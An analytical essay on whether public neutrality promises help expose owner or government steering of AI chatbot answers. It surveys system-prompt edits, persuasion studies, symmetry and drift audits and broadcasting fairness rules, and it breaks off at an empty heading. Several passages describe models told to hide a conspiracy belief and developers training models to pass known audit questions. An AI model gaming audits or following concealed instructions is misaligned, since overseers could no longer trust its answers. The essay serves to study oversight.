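# Neutrality commitments as a safeguard against owner or government control of AI answers

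## Who can steer an AI's answers, and what a neutrality commitment promises

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer people's questions in ordinary language, including questions about politics. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). A few companies own the systems that most of these people use. Each company can change what its system answers, and a government with power over the company can press it to make changes.

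A neutrality commitment, or restraint norm, is a developer's public promise that its AI will not favour a side on contested questions. A question is contested if informed people disagree about it because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. A settled fact does not become contested because one party dislikes it. Supporters hope such promises make political interference easier to notice and resist, while critics suspect they help disguise it.

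### Where an answer can be changed

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The developer sets those numbers in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. For a leading model this takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so developers don't repeat it to change one political answer. The developer selects the text, but outsiders write it, so anyone who can publish in bulk, such as state media, has a slow but inexpensive way to influence the model. Most large developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have little to inspect.

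Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, which shapes its manner and much of its judgment. This takes days or weeks and needs far less data than the earlier training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used some 56,000 conversations to train a scoring model that picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies. This raised a small, freely available model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat that of a much larger commercial model. Post-training can also shift a model's political lean. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked models 100 times each to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The French model Mixtral chose Biden 47 times before post-training and 100 times after.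 Outsiders can detect such a shift only by asking both versions the same questions, and developers often don't release the earlier one.

The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator, the company or person running the service, places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An employee with access can edit it in minutes, as happened with Grok. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such text can change a model's answers. The researchers gave seven leading models a 70-item political questionnaire under twelve personas, each described in 70 to 250 words, and once more with no persona. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while differences between the models accounted for less than 3%.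 The researchers acknowledge that the large figures are partly a result of the design, since they chose personas to span the political range, and picking one of five labels on a questionnaire is quite different from having a conversation. The design less easily explains why the models differed so little. If post-training had firmly fixed any model's views, that model's answers would have changed little between personas, and the differences between models would have been larger.

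Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. The operator chooses the search engine and can promote or block particular sites, with immediate effect. Website owners can write pages in the hope that a chatbot will use them. Users can usually see which pages an answer cites, but not which ones the operator excluded.

Filters are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and block what matches a rule. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note that developers could adapt safety tools such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard to politics, though these tools are poor at scoring political bias. Adding a name to a blocked list is quick, and a user who gets a refusal cannot see the list.

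The quick, easy changes to an AI's answers come late in the process, and an owner can reverse them before anybody has measured their effect. Changes to pretraining and post-training have more lasting effects, but they take longer and involve more people, any of whom might object or tell outsiders.

### Steering, capture, bias and error

Steering is a deliberate change to an AI system that moves its answers towards the views or interests of whoever controls it. Capture is lasting control of the answers for the controller's own ends. It is called owner capture when the company or its proprietor holds that control, and state capture when a government does. An edit to a system prompt that somebody reverses the next morning is steering but not capture. A state can gain control without owning the company, because a law, licence, contract or threat can lead the company's own engineers to make the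 change.

A slanted answer does not prove that an owner or government steered the model. Sixteen of the eighteen post-trained models that Potter and colleagues tested voted for Biden every time. All eighteen together declined 35.6% of questions about the harms of Biden's policies and 16.9% of questions about the harms of Trump's. The models came from rival firms and university groups in China and the West, so a coordinated effort to favor one American candidate is unlikely. The more likely cause is bias from the training data and from the people who rate answers, although Potter and colleagues could not say which part of post-training strengthened it.

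Chatbots also often make ordinary errors. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots on news, reports in *Introducing NewsBench* that 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's contained at least one false claim. Gemini, for instance, put the 2026 rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. At these error rates, one false political answer is very weak evidence that anyone caused it deliberately. Users are also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker "lied or made things up".

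Steering differs from bias and error because it is intentional. Outsiders cannot observe intention, but they can observe whether the answers moved on a particular date, all in one direction, and whether that direction suits whoever controls the system. To measure the change, they need a baseline, which can be a standard or an earlier record.

### How far conversation moves opinion

Steering an AI's answers matters because those answers can change people's political views. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with models instructed to argue for a political position. Agreement with the position rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, and by an estimated 15.9 points with the most persuasive set-up. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, newer models had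 an effect of 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, but among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Chats have less effect on which candidate people support. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which a chat shifted support in the 2024 American presidential race by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and it puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. Chats can also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a 12.8-point rise in petition signing. Potter and colleagues ran the experiment closest to everyday use, telling models to discuss the candidates' policies without telling them to persuade anyone. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants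 had widened from 0.7% to 4.6%.

These effects were measured on people who had agreed to take part and who, in Lin's study, knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would give to a campaign's chatbot unpaid. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* adds a general reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to a real campaign. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than the average, but hardly any is tens of times more persuasive. A campaign with a persuasive chatbot but no audience is therefore less of a concern. The argument is less reassuring about the owner of a chatbot that millions already consult, though none of these experiments measured what such an owner could achieve. Hackenburg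 and colleagues see the same risk, since suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if all sides had equal access. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which the chatbot was less persuasive to people who had first read that ChatGPT might lean against their party. A reputation for neutrality is therefore as useful to a developer who means to steer users as to an honest one.

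### What a promise of neutrality could mean

"Our AI is neutral" can mean that the AI declines to take sides, that it treats each side equally, or that it reports the evidence without favour. Suppose a user asks whether the government should give parents vouchers for private schools. A chatbot that declines to take sides will say it has no view and may stop there. One that treats each side equally will give the best case for vouchers and the best case against. One that reports the evidence will summarise the research on costs and test scores, but research cannot settle how to weigh parental choice against a common school system, so on that question it too has to lay out both positions.

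Now suppose the user asks whether Biden won the 2020 election. He did. The states certified the result, and the lawsuits that tried to overturn it failed. An AI that reports the evidence will say so, while one that declines to answer withholds a plain fact. An AI that mechanically treats both sides equally creates false balance, because it presents the certified count and the claim of a stolen election as if they had similar support. A developer that promises neutrality without saying which version it means can choose any of these answers. It can also decide which questions count as contested, and so steer answers by treating an unwelcome fact as contested.

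Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that full political neutrality is impossible. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. No one could fully verify neutrality either, since an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. There are also technical obstacles. People select and rate the training data, and because a model's output varies by chance, a system that is neutral on average can still lean in a given reply. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

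Four of the eight ways to approximate neutrality concern a single answer: refusing, replying without really answering, setting out all reasonable views, or labelling the answer's lean. Three concern a whole system: it can treat everyone alike, it can match its leaning to each user's, or its developer can disclose the leaning. Treating everyone alike is written as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the system, x the question, and K and L two sets of background data. The eighth is diversity across all the models in use. Several of these conflict. For example, a company that gave every user the same answer and a company that gave conservatives a conservative chatbot could both claim to approximate neutrality.

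The impossibility argument weakens some promises more than others. Its point about silence applies most to declining to answer. Its point about the middle applies to a chatbot that voices moderate opinions, and much less to one that states each side's case, though somebody must still choose the sides. The argument does not rule out a promise to approximate neutrality in a stated way, to a degree that others can measure. Such measurement seems possible. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, reports that among ten models the open-source ones showed more political bias.

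The most practical measure of neutrality comes from Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His paper *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval." Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents the different views, including their own. The neutral answer is the one that the same share of each side approves, with that share as high as possible. In a hypothetical example, an answer that 55% of each side approves would beat one approved by 80% of one side and 30% of the other, or by 20% of each. Stray rejects the easier standard of having no effect on anyone's opinions, because an AI trained to meet it would have to hide good arguments, or lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. He also rejects objectivity as insufficient, because a writer can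 mislead with true facts by leaving some out.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests that such answers exist. It reports 208,152 ratings by 7,434 people on 20 American controversies. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answer on school vouchers reached 0.70. The answer that presented a balanced view was best by Stray's measure on 60% of the issues, and the next most successful answer was best on 15%.

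The definition is weakest on settled facts, however, because people can approve of an answer that isn't accurate. Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many, which would admit the stolen-election claim. He argues that people who care about accuracy will not approve a text that omits the court rulings, and that it is better for a widely held belief to be rejected on its merits than left out. That may be right, but equal approval also requires that those who reject the election result feel fairly represented, which pulls the text back towards false balance. Stray also points out that someone could plant enough material in the training data to make a fringe view look widespread, and the AI would then have to include it.

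## Why a public promise of neutrality could expose steering

Even a flawed definition of neutrality can help outsiders catch steering. The argument is that a public promise gives outsiders a baseline for judging an AI's answers. They can swap the two sides of a dispute and compare the answers without knowing which side is right or what the owner intended. If the answers fail the comparison, the developer has broken its promise, and employees, journalists, customers and courts can act on the breach. An owner who expects this has less reason to steer. The argument depends on every step, and each can fail.

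### Noticing a change and judging it

Suppose a chatbot's answers on immigration become noticeably harsher. A company that has promised not to favour a side can't reply that it is entitled to its opinions, as a company without such a promise could. It has to argue that the old answers were slanted or that the new ones aren't.

Outsiders can notice the change without a promise, however. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a statistical test that compares a model with its own past. An auditor asks a chatbot a few general questions on a topic, several times each, saves the answers, and repeats the process some time later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the two batches many times. If fewer than 5% of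 these random splits are as dissimilar as the real batches, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

To evaluate the test, Kröger and Barkett added religious instructions to system prompts. The test detected 73 of 77 such changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. They also told models to believe a conspiracy theory and let it influence their answers without mentioning it. The auditor asked about politics in general, not the theory, but the test still missed at most one of 62 changes in each of three models. It raised no more than one false alarm per model in each experiment.

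The method's weakness is that it reacts to any change. Even typing errors in a system prompt can set it off, and it doesn't show which side a change favours or whether the change made the answers fairer. At a 5% threshold, an auditor who checked twenty topics every week would expect about one false alarm a week. The method also misses steering that was already present when the auditor saved the first answers, and Kröger and Barkett tried it only on system prompts, not on retraining or search results. Outsiders can therefore use a record of old answers to decide when to look closely, but they need a standard to judge whether what they find is wrong. A promise of neutrality could be that standard.

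### Swapping the sides

Testing a chatbot for even-handedness takes much less knowledge of gun control than checking whether an article on the subject is correct. The tester asks for a speech in favour of stricter gun laws, then uses the same wording to ask for one against them. If one request yields a page of confident prose and the other yields a few hedged lines or a refusal, the chatbot has treated the sides differently. The tester can find this out without having an opinion on guns or seeing the owner's emails. Paired-prompt audits are based on this idea, though analysing their results statistically takes more care.

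Swapping the sides in a request and comparing the answers avoids part of the argument that neutrality can't be verified, because testers don't have to measure an answer's consequences or the intentions behind it. The comparison can also reveal bias that no single answer could. A refusal looks neutral by itself, but as Fisher and colleagues point out, a model that refuses political requests about only one side is biased as a whole. Testers can also ask the same question as different users, mentioning a church in one version and a trade union in the other, or request criticism of the leaders of different countries.

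A symmetry test works only if the two requests deserve the same treatment. If a tester asks for the criminal records of two politicians, and only one has a conviction, honest answers will differ. Requests for a speech, a joke or a summary of what one side believes are easier to match than requests for a verdict. The tester still has to judge whether the pair is fair. This takes less judgment than deciding who is right about guns, but a developer who fails the test can always dispute the tester's decision.

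A failed test does not prove steering, since the cause may be unintended bias from training. But a developer that promised equal treatment, and not merely good intentions, has broken its promise whatever the cause. Such a promise is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove a motive. However, an honest developer with a biased model will also break it from the first day.

### Who would act on a breach

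Many people can punish a company a little, for example by leaving its chatbot, but almost nobody can punish it much alone. Citizens have the same difficulty with their rulers. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses policing a government as a coordination problem, in which limits on officials last only if the officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask how people can enforce rules without a central authority to do it for them. Ordinary people can withdraw their cooperation or damage an offender's reputation, but they need a shared scheme for what counts as punishable. An institution can supply the scheme by announcing it, but in their model this works only if the scheme has qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality.

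A neutrality commitment could supply such a scheme for AI. Conservatives and progressives will not agree on the right answer about abortion, so they will not jointly punish a company for a wrong one, but they might agree that a company that promised to treat them alike should do so. If the owner tells an engineer to edit the system prompt to favor one side, the engineer can cite the promise and object, or leak the instruction to a journalist. A broken promise is a simpler story to report than a dispute over whether the answers are biased. A business customer can also write the promise into a contract. Consumer law in many countries forbids false claims about a product, so a court may be able to act on a specific promise, though probably not on one as vague as "We strive to be fair."

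The weak point of a public neutrality promise is that steering usually benefits somebody besides the owner. Users whose side gains have a reason to stay quiet or to call the new answers a correction, and the shared effort to expose steering then breaks down along party lines.

### When steering stops paying

An owner deciding whether to steer can weigh the gain, G, against the risk, which depends on the probability p that outsiders detect the steering and the owner's loss L if they do. Steering is worthwhile for the owner as long as G is greater than p × L. If, for illustration, G is 10 and L is 30, steering stops being worthwhile once p exceeds one third. A public promise of neutrality can raise p, because more people know what to look for, and L, because an owner who is caught can be accused of deceit as well as bias.

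| Situation | G | p | L | p × L | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| A promise makes detection more likely | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | No |
| A promise makes the loss larger | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | No |
| A promise does a little of both | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | No |
| It does both, but users also trust the AI more | 15 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| The owner hardly minds the loss | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

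The row with the gain of 15 reflects the suspicion that a promise of neutrality helps steering succeed, because users are easier to steer when they think a chatbot is neutral. The worst case is a promise that users believe and nobody checks, because it raises G without changing p.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent. Suppose a developer that steers has a 0.4 chance of being caught, while an honest one has a 0.1 chance of being wrongly accused and suffering the same loss of 30. Honesty then reduces the expected loss by only (0.4 − 0.1) × 30 = 9, so steering for a gain of 10 is worthwhile again. An audit that can't tell steering from ordinary bias therefore reduces the incentive to be honest, as well as wasting developers' time.

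Detecting steering doesn't deter an owner who doesn't mind the consequences. In *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for holding AI systems to standards of honesty, Evans and colleagues argue that the worst offenders may be the ones who care least about their reputation, and that a sanction works only if it is worse for the offender than complying. A very rich owner who values political influence above the company's profits may be undeterred for both reasons.

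Under state capture, the government can also impose a penalty, R, on a company that refuses to steer. The company then gains more by steering if G + R is greater than p × L. If losing its licence would cost the company 40, G + R is 50 and p × L is at most 30, so it steers even if it is certain to be caught. A government that controls the courts and the press can also reduce L by making sure that nobody in the country imposes the loss. A promise may still help foreign researchers describe the steering, but it won't prevent it.

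### Promises that an owner can rewrite

Economists and political scientists have studied the similar problem of a ruler who borrows money and can't be forced to repay it. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North uses Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two reasons to believe a promise. A commitment has motivational credibility if the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if that person cannot break it, like Ulysses tied to the mast. The deterrence model describes motivational credibility, which lasts only while keeping the promise serves the promiser's interests better than breaking it.

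The prospect of future losses tends to deter steering less when the stakes are high. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains why a king's interest in his reputation did not protect his lenders. A king fighting a war for survival cared much less about whether he could borrow in ten years' time. An AI owner facing a hostile government or a decisive election might likewise value a future loss of 30 at no more than 7 or 8 today, which is less than the gain of 10 from steering even if detection is certain. Rulers also defaulted when they found another source of funds. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. A developer would similarly be freer to break its promise if government contracts could replace its lost subscribers.

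According to North and Weingast, the solution was to stop the king from deciding alone whether to repay his loans. James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year in 1617, refused to repay it when the year ended, and left his lenders waiting until 1628, after his death. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and changed the rules. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The settlement also set out what conduct would justify removing a king, and two recent removals made that threat believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders had come to trust the Crown's promise to repay.

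A neutrality pledge on a company's website is like the English king's word before 1688, because the owner can edit the page as easily as the system prompt. A developer could come closer to the arrangement after 1688 by requiring someone the owner can't dismiss to approve any political change to the prompt in advance, publishing every version, and giving outside auditors access. These measures don't guarantee neutrality. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more parties a veto makes a government's promises more believable only when partisan interests are structured in certain ways. By the same reasoning, a supervisory board made up of the owner's political allies would approve the steering.

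AI users are also in a weaker position than lenders. A lender knows on the due date whether the money has arrived, and England's wealthy lenders had representatives in Parliament. AI users have no such representatives and often can't tell that anyone has steered an answer. They are closer to the voters North describes, who find it hard to measure what politicians have delivered in return for their votes and have little incentive to find out.

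### Other baselines a developer could offer

A developer could also give outsiders a baseline by declaring a viewpoint, as some newspapers do, and saying that its chatbot answers as a socialist or a Catholic would. Users could then allow for the slant, and a developer that can't remove a model's lean would at least be telling the truth about it. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so some users would welcome the choice. But Fisher and colleagues rate disclosure well only for clarity and users' control, not for fairness or safety, because biased content can still do harm when it is labelled. A declared viewpoint also doesn't limit the owner very much. If a declared conservative chatbot becomes more conservative before an election, it's hard to say what promise the owner has broken. A promise of neutrality adds a limit on the direction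 in which the owner may push, which matters more the larger the chatbot's audience is.

A promise of accuracy handles some cases better than a promise of neutrality. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, a chatbot can pass a crude symmetry test by creating false balance, which a promise of accuracy rules out. Fisher and colleagues also note that a developer who wants to represent every viewpoint may have to draw on poorer sources for some of them. But an owner can keep a promise of accuracy and still steer answers by choosing which facts to mention or which requests to refuse. The promise also helps little with questions of value, such as how a country should weigh liberty against equality. *Truthful AI* likewise treats impartiality as a separate tier of standard.

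Accuracy also requires someone to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are a broader category than lies and easier to assess. Institutions would evaluate systems against this standard before and after release. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. A captured institution could certify only the systems that repeat the government's account of a war or an epidemic, and the certificate would make users more inclined to believe them. The symmetry test is less vulnerable to capture because anyone can run it, publish the prompts and let opponents repeat it. It needs no single judge as long as people agree that the pairs are fair. But if a government office had the final word on which systems are neutral, political interests would have as much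 reason to capture it as an office that decides what is true.

A third alternative is to publish a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, with no limit on what its rules may say. Outsiders can check the model's answers against the text, and if the developer keeps old versions online, they can see when a rule changed. A specification can also be more exact than a general promise of neutrality. But publication exposes only secret steering. A developer could openly require its AI to always defend the ruling party, and the AI would be following its specification when it did so. A commitment to neutrality would forbid that rule, but such commitments usually lack the detail that a specification can provide. The two work best together, in a specification that states which version of neutrality the developer means and how the AI should answer when the evidence is lopsided.

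### Who decides what is contested

Any sensible combination of these promises would commit a developer to accuracy on settled facts and neutrality on contested questions. An owner who controls which questions count as settled can then steer the AI without breaking either promise. The owner can classify an inconvenient fact as contested, so that the AI presents a documented massacre as a matter on which accounts differ. Or the owner can classify an ongoing dispute as settled, so that the AI states one country's claim to a territory as fact and treats the other claim as an error. If a tester objects, the developer can reply that the pair was unfair. Fisher and colleagues face the same problem in their proposal that an AI should present all "reasonable" views. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left the word vague.

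A developer could make the trick harder by publishing its criteria before a dispute arises, such as treating a final court judgment or a broad scientific consensus as settling a question of fact. It could also publish each reclassification with a date and a reason, so that outsiders could notice if a question changed category a week after the owner complained about it. Outsiders could also apply the symmetry test to how the developer classifies questions. They would collect claims that embarrass each party and have similar evidence behind them, then check whether the developer demands more proof for claims that embarrass one party than for those that embarrass the other. This test leaves less for an arbiter of truth to decide, but someone must still judge whether the evidence is similar, and whoever does so could be captured.

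An owner can also leave the sorting alone and steer answers on subjects that nobody tests. American audits compare Democrats with Republicans. A chatbot could treat the two parties identically and still favour its owner's businesses, play down the case for regulating AI, or soften criticism of a foreign government that its owner depends on. Some of these subjects have no obvious opposite for testers to swap in. Testers can compare the owner with other executives, but no two executives have the same record. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them, and an owner can steer so slightly that p stays close to zero. The conspiracy experiment by Kröger and Barkett is somewhat reassuring, because general political questions exposed instructions about a theory that the questions never mentioned. But those instructions gave the model a believer's whole outlook, which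 affects answers on many subjects, while an order never to bring up one lawsuit might not affect any other answers.

Real cases can show how much these objections matter, although they are a biased sample because they include only steering that someone noticed. A promise also deserves little credit if people caught and reversed the steering without relying on it. It is therefore useful to ask of each case whether there was a promise, who noticed the steering and how, and whether anyone reversed it.

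## What impartiality duties did in broadcasting

Governments have required broadcasters to treat political disputes fairly for much of the history of radio and television. A station's owner can't change a legal duty the way an AI developer can edit a pledge on its website. But somebody has to judge whether a station has complied, and that person may owe their job to politicians. The United States, Britain and Hungary all imposed such duties, with very different results.

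### The American Fairness Doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, set out the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. Lawmakers at the time worried that the three main networks could set a biased public agenda, according to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a 2011 report for Congress, says a station had to spend a reasonable share of its time on controversial issues of public importance and make room for contrasting views on them. It had to work out who could best present the other side, without waiting for opponents to ask, and broadcast them at its own expense if no sponsor came forward. After a personal attack, it had to send the target a tape or script and offer time to reply. Penalties ranged from an order to grant airtime to loss of the licence.

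The FCC judged whether a station had tried in good faith to present a fair cross-section of opinion, not which view was correct. In principle, it could therefore stay out of the dispute, much like a tester who swaps the sides in a request to a chatbot. In practice, judging a station's coverage was laborious and subjective. An official quoted in the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) described how his staff played tapes from stations up to 2,000 miles away and timed each side with stopwatches. They then had to decide what the words meant, and whether an advertisement was really "pro-nuclear power" or about something else.

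Audiences sometimes used the doctrine as its supporters had hoped. In Jackson, Mississippi, Black residents and the United Church of Christ opposed the licence of WLBT, a television station that promoted segregation, after volunteers had monitored a week of its programmes. The FCC renewed the licence for a year without a hearing. In 1966 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that representatives of the audience had a right to take part and that the FCC hadn't justified skipping the hearing (*Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal*, Michigan Law Review, 1967). The FCC then had to examine whether WLBT had given opposing views a reasonable opportunity, and the owners eventually lost the licence. The duty gave outsiders a complaint they could prove, but they needed a court ruling to get the FCC to consider it properly.

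### Complaints as a political weapon

The governing party also used the doctrine against its critics. In the early 1960s, hundreds of small radio stations carried right-wing commentators, such as the preacher Carl McIntire, who attacked President Kennedy. *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio* (Matzko 2020), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a White House recording from August 1963 in which Kennedy says that the FCC "ought to be able to do something about Life Line", one of the programmes.

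In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975), Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with the participants. Kennedy wanted the Senate to ratify a treaty limiting nuclear tests. A citizens' committee founded at his request answered almost every broadcast against the treaty with a letter demanding time to reply under the fairness doctrine. The Senate ratified the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the White House saw that it could use the doctrine to counter broadcasts opposing its policies.

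In 1964 the Democratic National Committee repeated the exercise on a larger scale to help elect Lyndon Johnson. Wayne Phillips, who ran it, first taped broadcasts in his basement, and the committee later paid about $10,000 for a monitoring service. To hide its role, the committee set up a supposedly bipartisan council and attached it to a defunct institute that still had a tax exemption. Bill Ruder, whose public-relations firm worked on the campaign, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The FCC later quoted this remark as evidence of what "the Administration" had done. Friendly describes it as a party operation, although he had little doubt that the White House approved.

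The campaign's lawyer claimed that 1,035 letters had won 1,678 hours of free airtime. Matzko gives Phillips's figure as 1,700 free broadcasts, which is easier to believe, because 1,678 hours would average more than an hour and a half per letter. Phillips told the committee that the airtime mattered less than "inhibiting the political activity" of the broadcasts.

It is impossible to calculate how much of the damage the complaints caused, because they overlapped with other efforts against the same broadcasters. According to Matzko, McIntire's programme fell from 398 stations in 1965 to 183 two years later, and most other conservative programmes lost between a third and a half of their stations. But tax officials had also audited these broadcasters at the administration's prompting, and several lost their tax exemptions and then much of their funding. The National Council of Churches ran its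 own campaign against them after the election. The historian Heather Hendershot considers the doctrine the most powerful of the tools used, according to MIT's *Before Fox News*, which summarises her work.

The tactic was well suited to pressuring small stations because a complaint cost little more than a stamp, while a free reply took up airtime that the station could have sold. Many rural stations depended on the preachers' payments. The doctrine also didn't require complainants to reveal who was backing them. Letting anyone complain mattered most in the American case, but it helped a party in power as much as it helped the residents of Jackson.

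### Red Lion and repeal

One of these disputes began in November 1964, when a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack on Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Johnson's Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station sent him its price list. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1969. The court reasoned that the government could attach conditions to the use of frequencies because they were scarce, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. It dismissed the concern that stations would drop controversial subjects to avoid demands for reply, calling it "at best, speculative."

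The judges didn't know about the Democratic committee's role in the case. Friendly found that the committee had promised to buy 50,000 copies of Cook's book and had helped him with his complaint. The committee's lawyer had already reported in confidence that its letters "may have inhibited the stations", a danger that the court thought speculative.

The doctrine occasionally worked against a president. In 1971 the FCC, whose chairman Richard Nixon had appointed, found that the three networks had carried five of Nixon's speeches on the Vietnam War and no comparable speech by an opponent. It told them to broadcast at least one, and they did. Nixon's staff still saw the FCC as a possible means of acting against the media. The 1985 report quotes a memorandum in which an aide proposed an official system for monitoring the media through the FCC and noted that Nixon had asked for action against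 unfair coverage 21 times in 30 days.

By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine did more harm than good. Officials of both parties had tried to use it to intimidate broadcasters. Stations could avoid trouble by avoiding controversial issues, because the FCC punished one-sided coverage far more often than a lack of coverage. The FCC had also refused to renew the licence of WXUR, an evangelical station that broadcast much more political argument than most. Cable and new stations had also weakened the argument that scarce frequencies justified the doctrine. An appeals court ruled in 1986 that Congress had never written the doctrine into law, and the FCC abolished it in 1987.

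The evidence that stations censored themselves was suggestive at best. The National Association of Broadcasters, which had long wanted to challenge the doctrine, supplied 45 examples, some anonymous, and the FCC's chairman had already criticised the scarcity argument. But stations had little reason to tell the regulator that licensed them which programmes they had been afraid to make, and the Democratic campaign's private reports also suggest self-censorship. A chatbot developer under a duty of balance would be similarly tempted to have its system decline political questions.

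### Due impartiality in Britain

In Britain the duty binds broadcasters but not newspapers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes the detailed rules and judges complaints. Ofcom's *Section five* defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. They must give views due weight, and on major controversies they must include a wide range of significant views, in one programme or across clearly linked programmes. This avoids the absurd results of timing each side, but it leaves much to Ofcom's judgment. *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2024), also from Ofcom, states that Ofcom "considers each case on its facts".

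Rule 5.4 bars the company that provides a service from using it to express any opinion of its own on political controversies or current policy. This is stricter than the rule for presenters, who may give their own opinions outside news programmes as long as other views get a proper hearing. An AI developer under an equivalent of Rule 5.4 couldn't have its chatbot argue the company's case against AI regulation.

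These rules worked well against a foreign state. In 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, Ofcom opened ten investigations into RT, a news channel funded by the Russian government. It found seven breaches and fined RT £200,000. Anybody could replay the programmes, and Ofcom didn't depend on Moscow for its budget or appointments. Ofcom established that the coverage was slanted, but Moscow kept its control of the channel, which remained on British television until 2022.

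Ofcom and the BBC are less independent of the British government. Ministers choose the chair of each. They also set the licence fee, the BBC's main source of income, and froze it for two years in 2022. About once a decade, they negotiate the royal charter under which the BBC operates. Richard Sharp resigned as the BBC's chair in 2023 after an inquiry found that he hadn't properly disclosed his role in helping Boris Johnson, the prime minister who nominated him, get a loan. This doesn't show that any minister changed a programme. But pressure through money and appointments would mostly affect which stories the BBC chose not to pursue, and audiences would find it difficult to complain about those omissions.

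Until March 2017, the BBC's own governing body had the last word on most complaints about its impartiality. Ofcom now applies its rules to the BBC, though viewers normally have to complain to the BBC first. Oversight by an outside regulator made the British duty more credible. Rival newspapers also helped to enforce it, because they have commercial and political reasons to look for the BBC's mistakes. In November 2025 the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memorandum about a BBC documentary that had spliced together two parts of a Donald Trump speech, spoken nearly an hour apart. Readers could compare the programme with the full speech, and the BBC's director-general and head of news resigned within a week. However, the programme had aired a year earlier, and the edit became a scandal only after an insider's memorandum was leaked.

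### False balance on climate change

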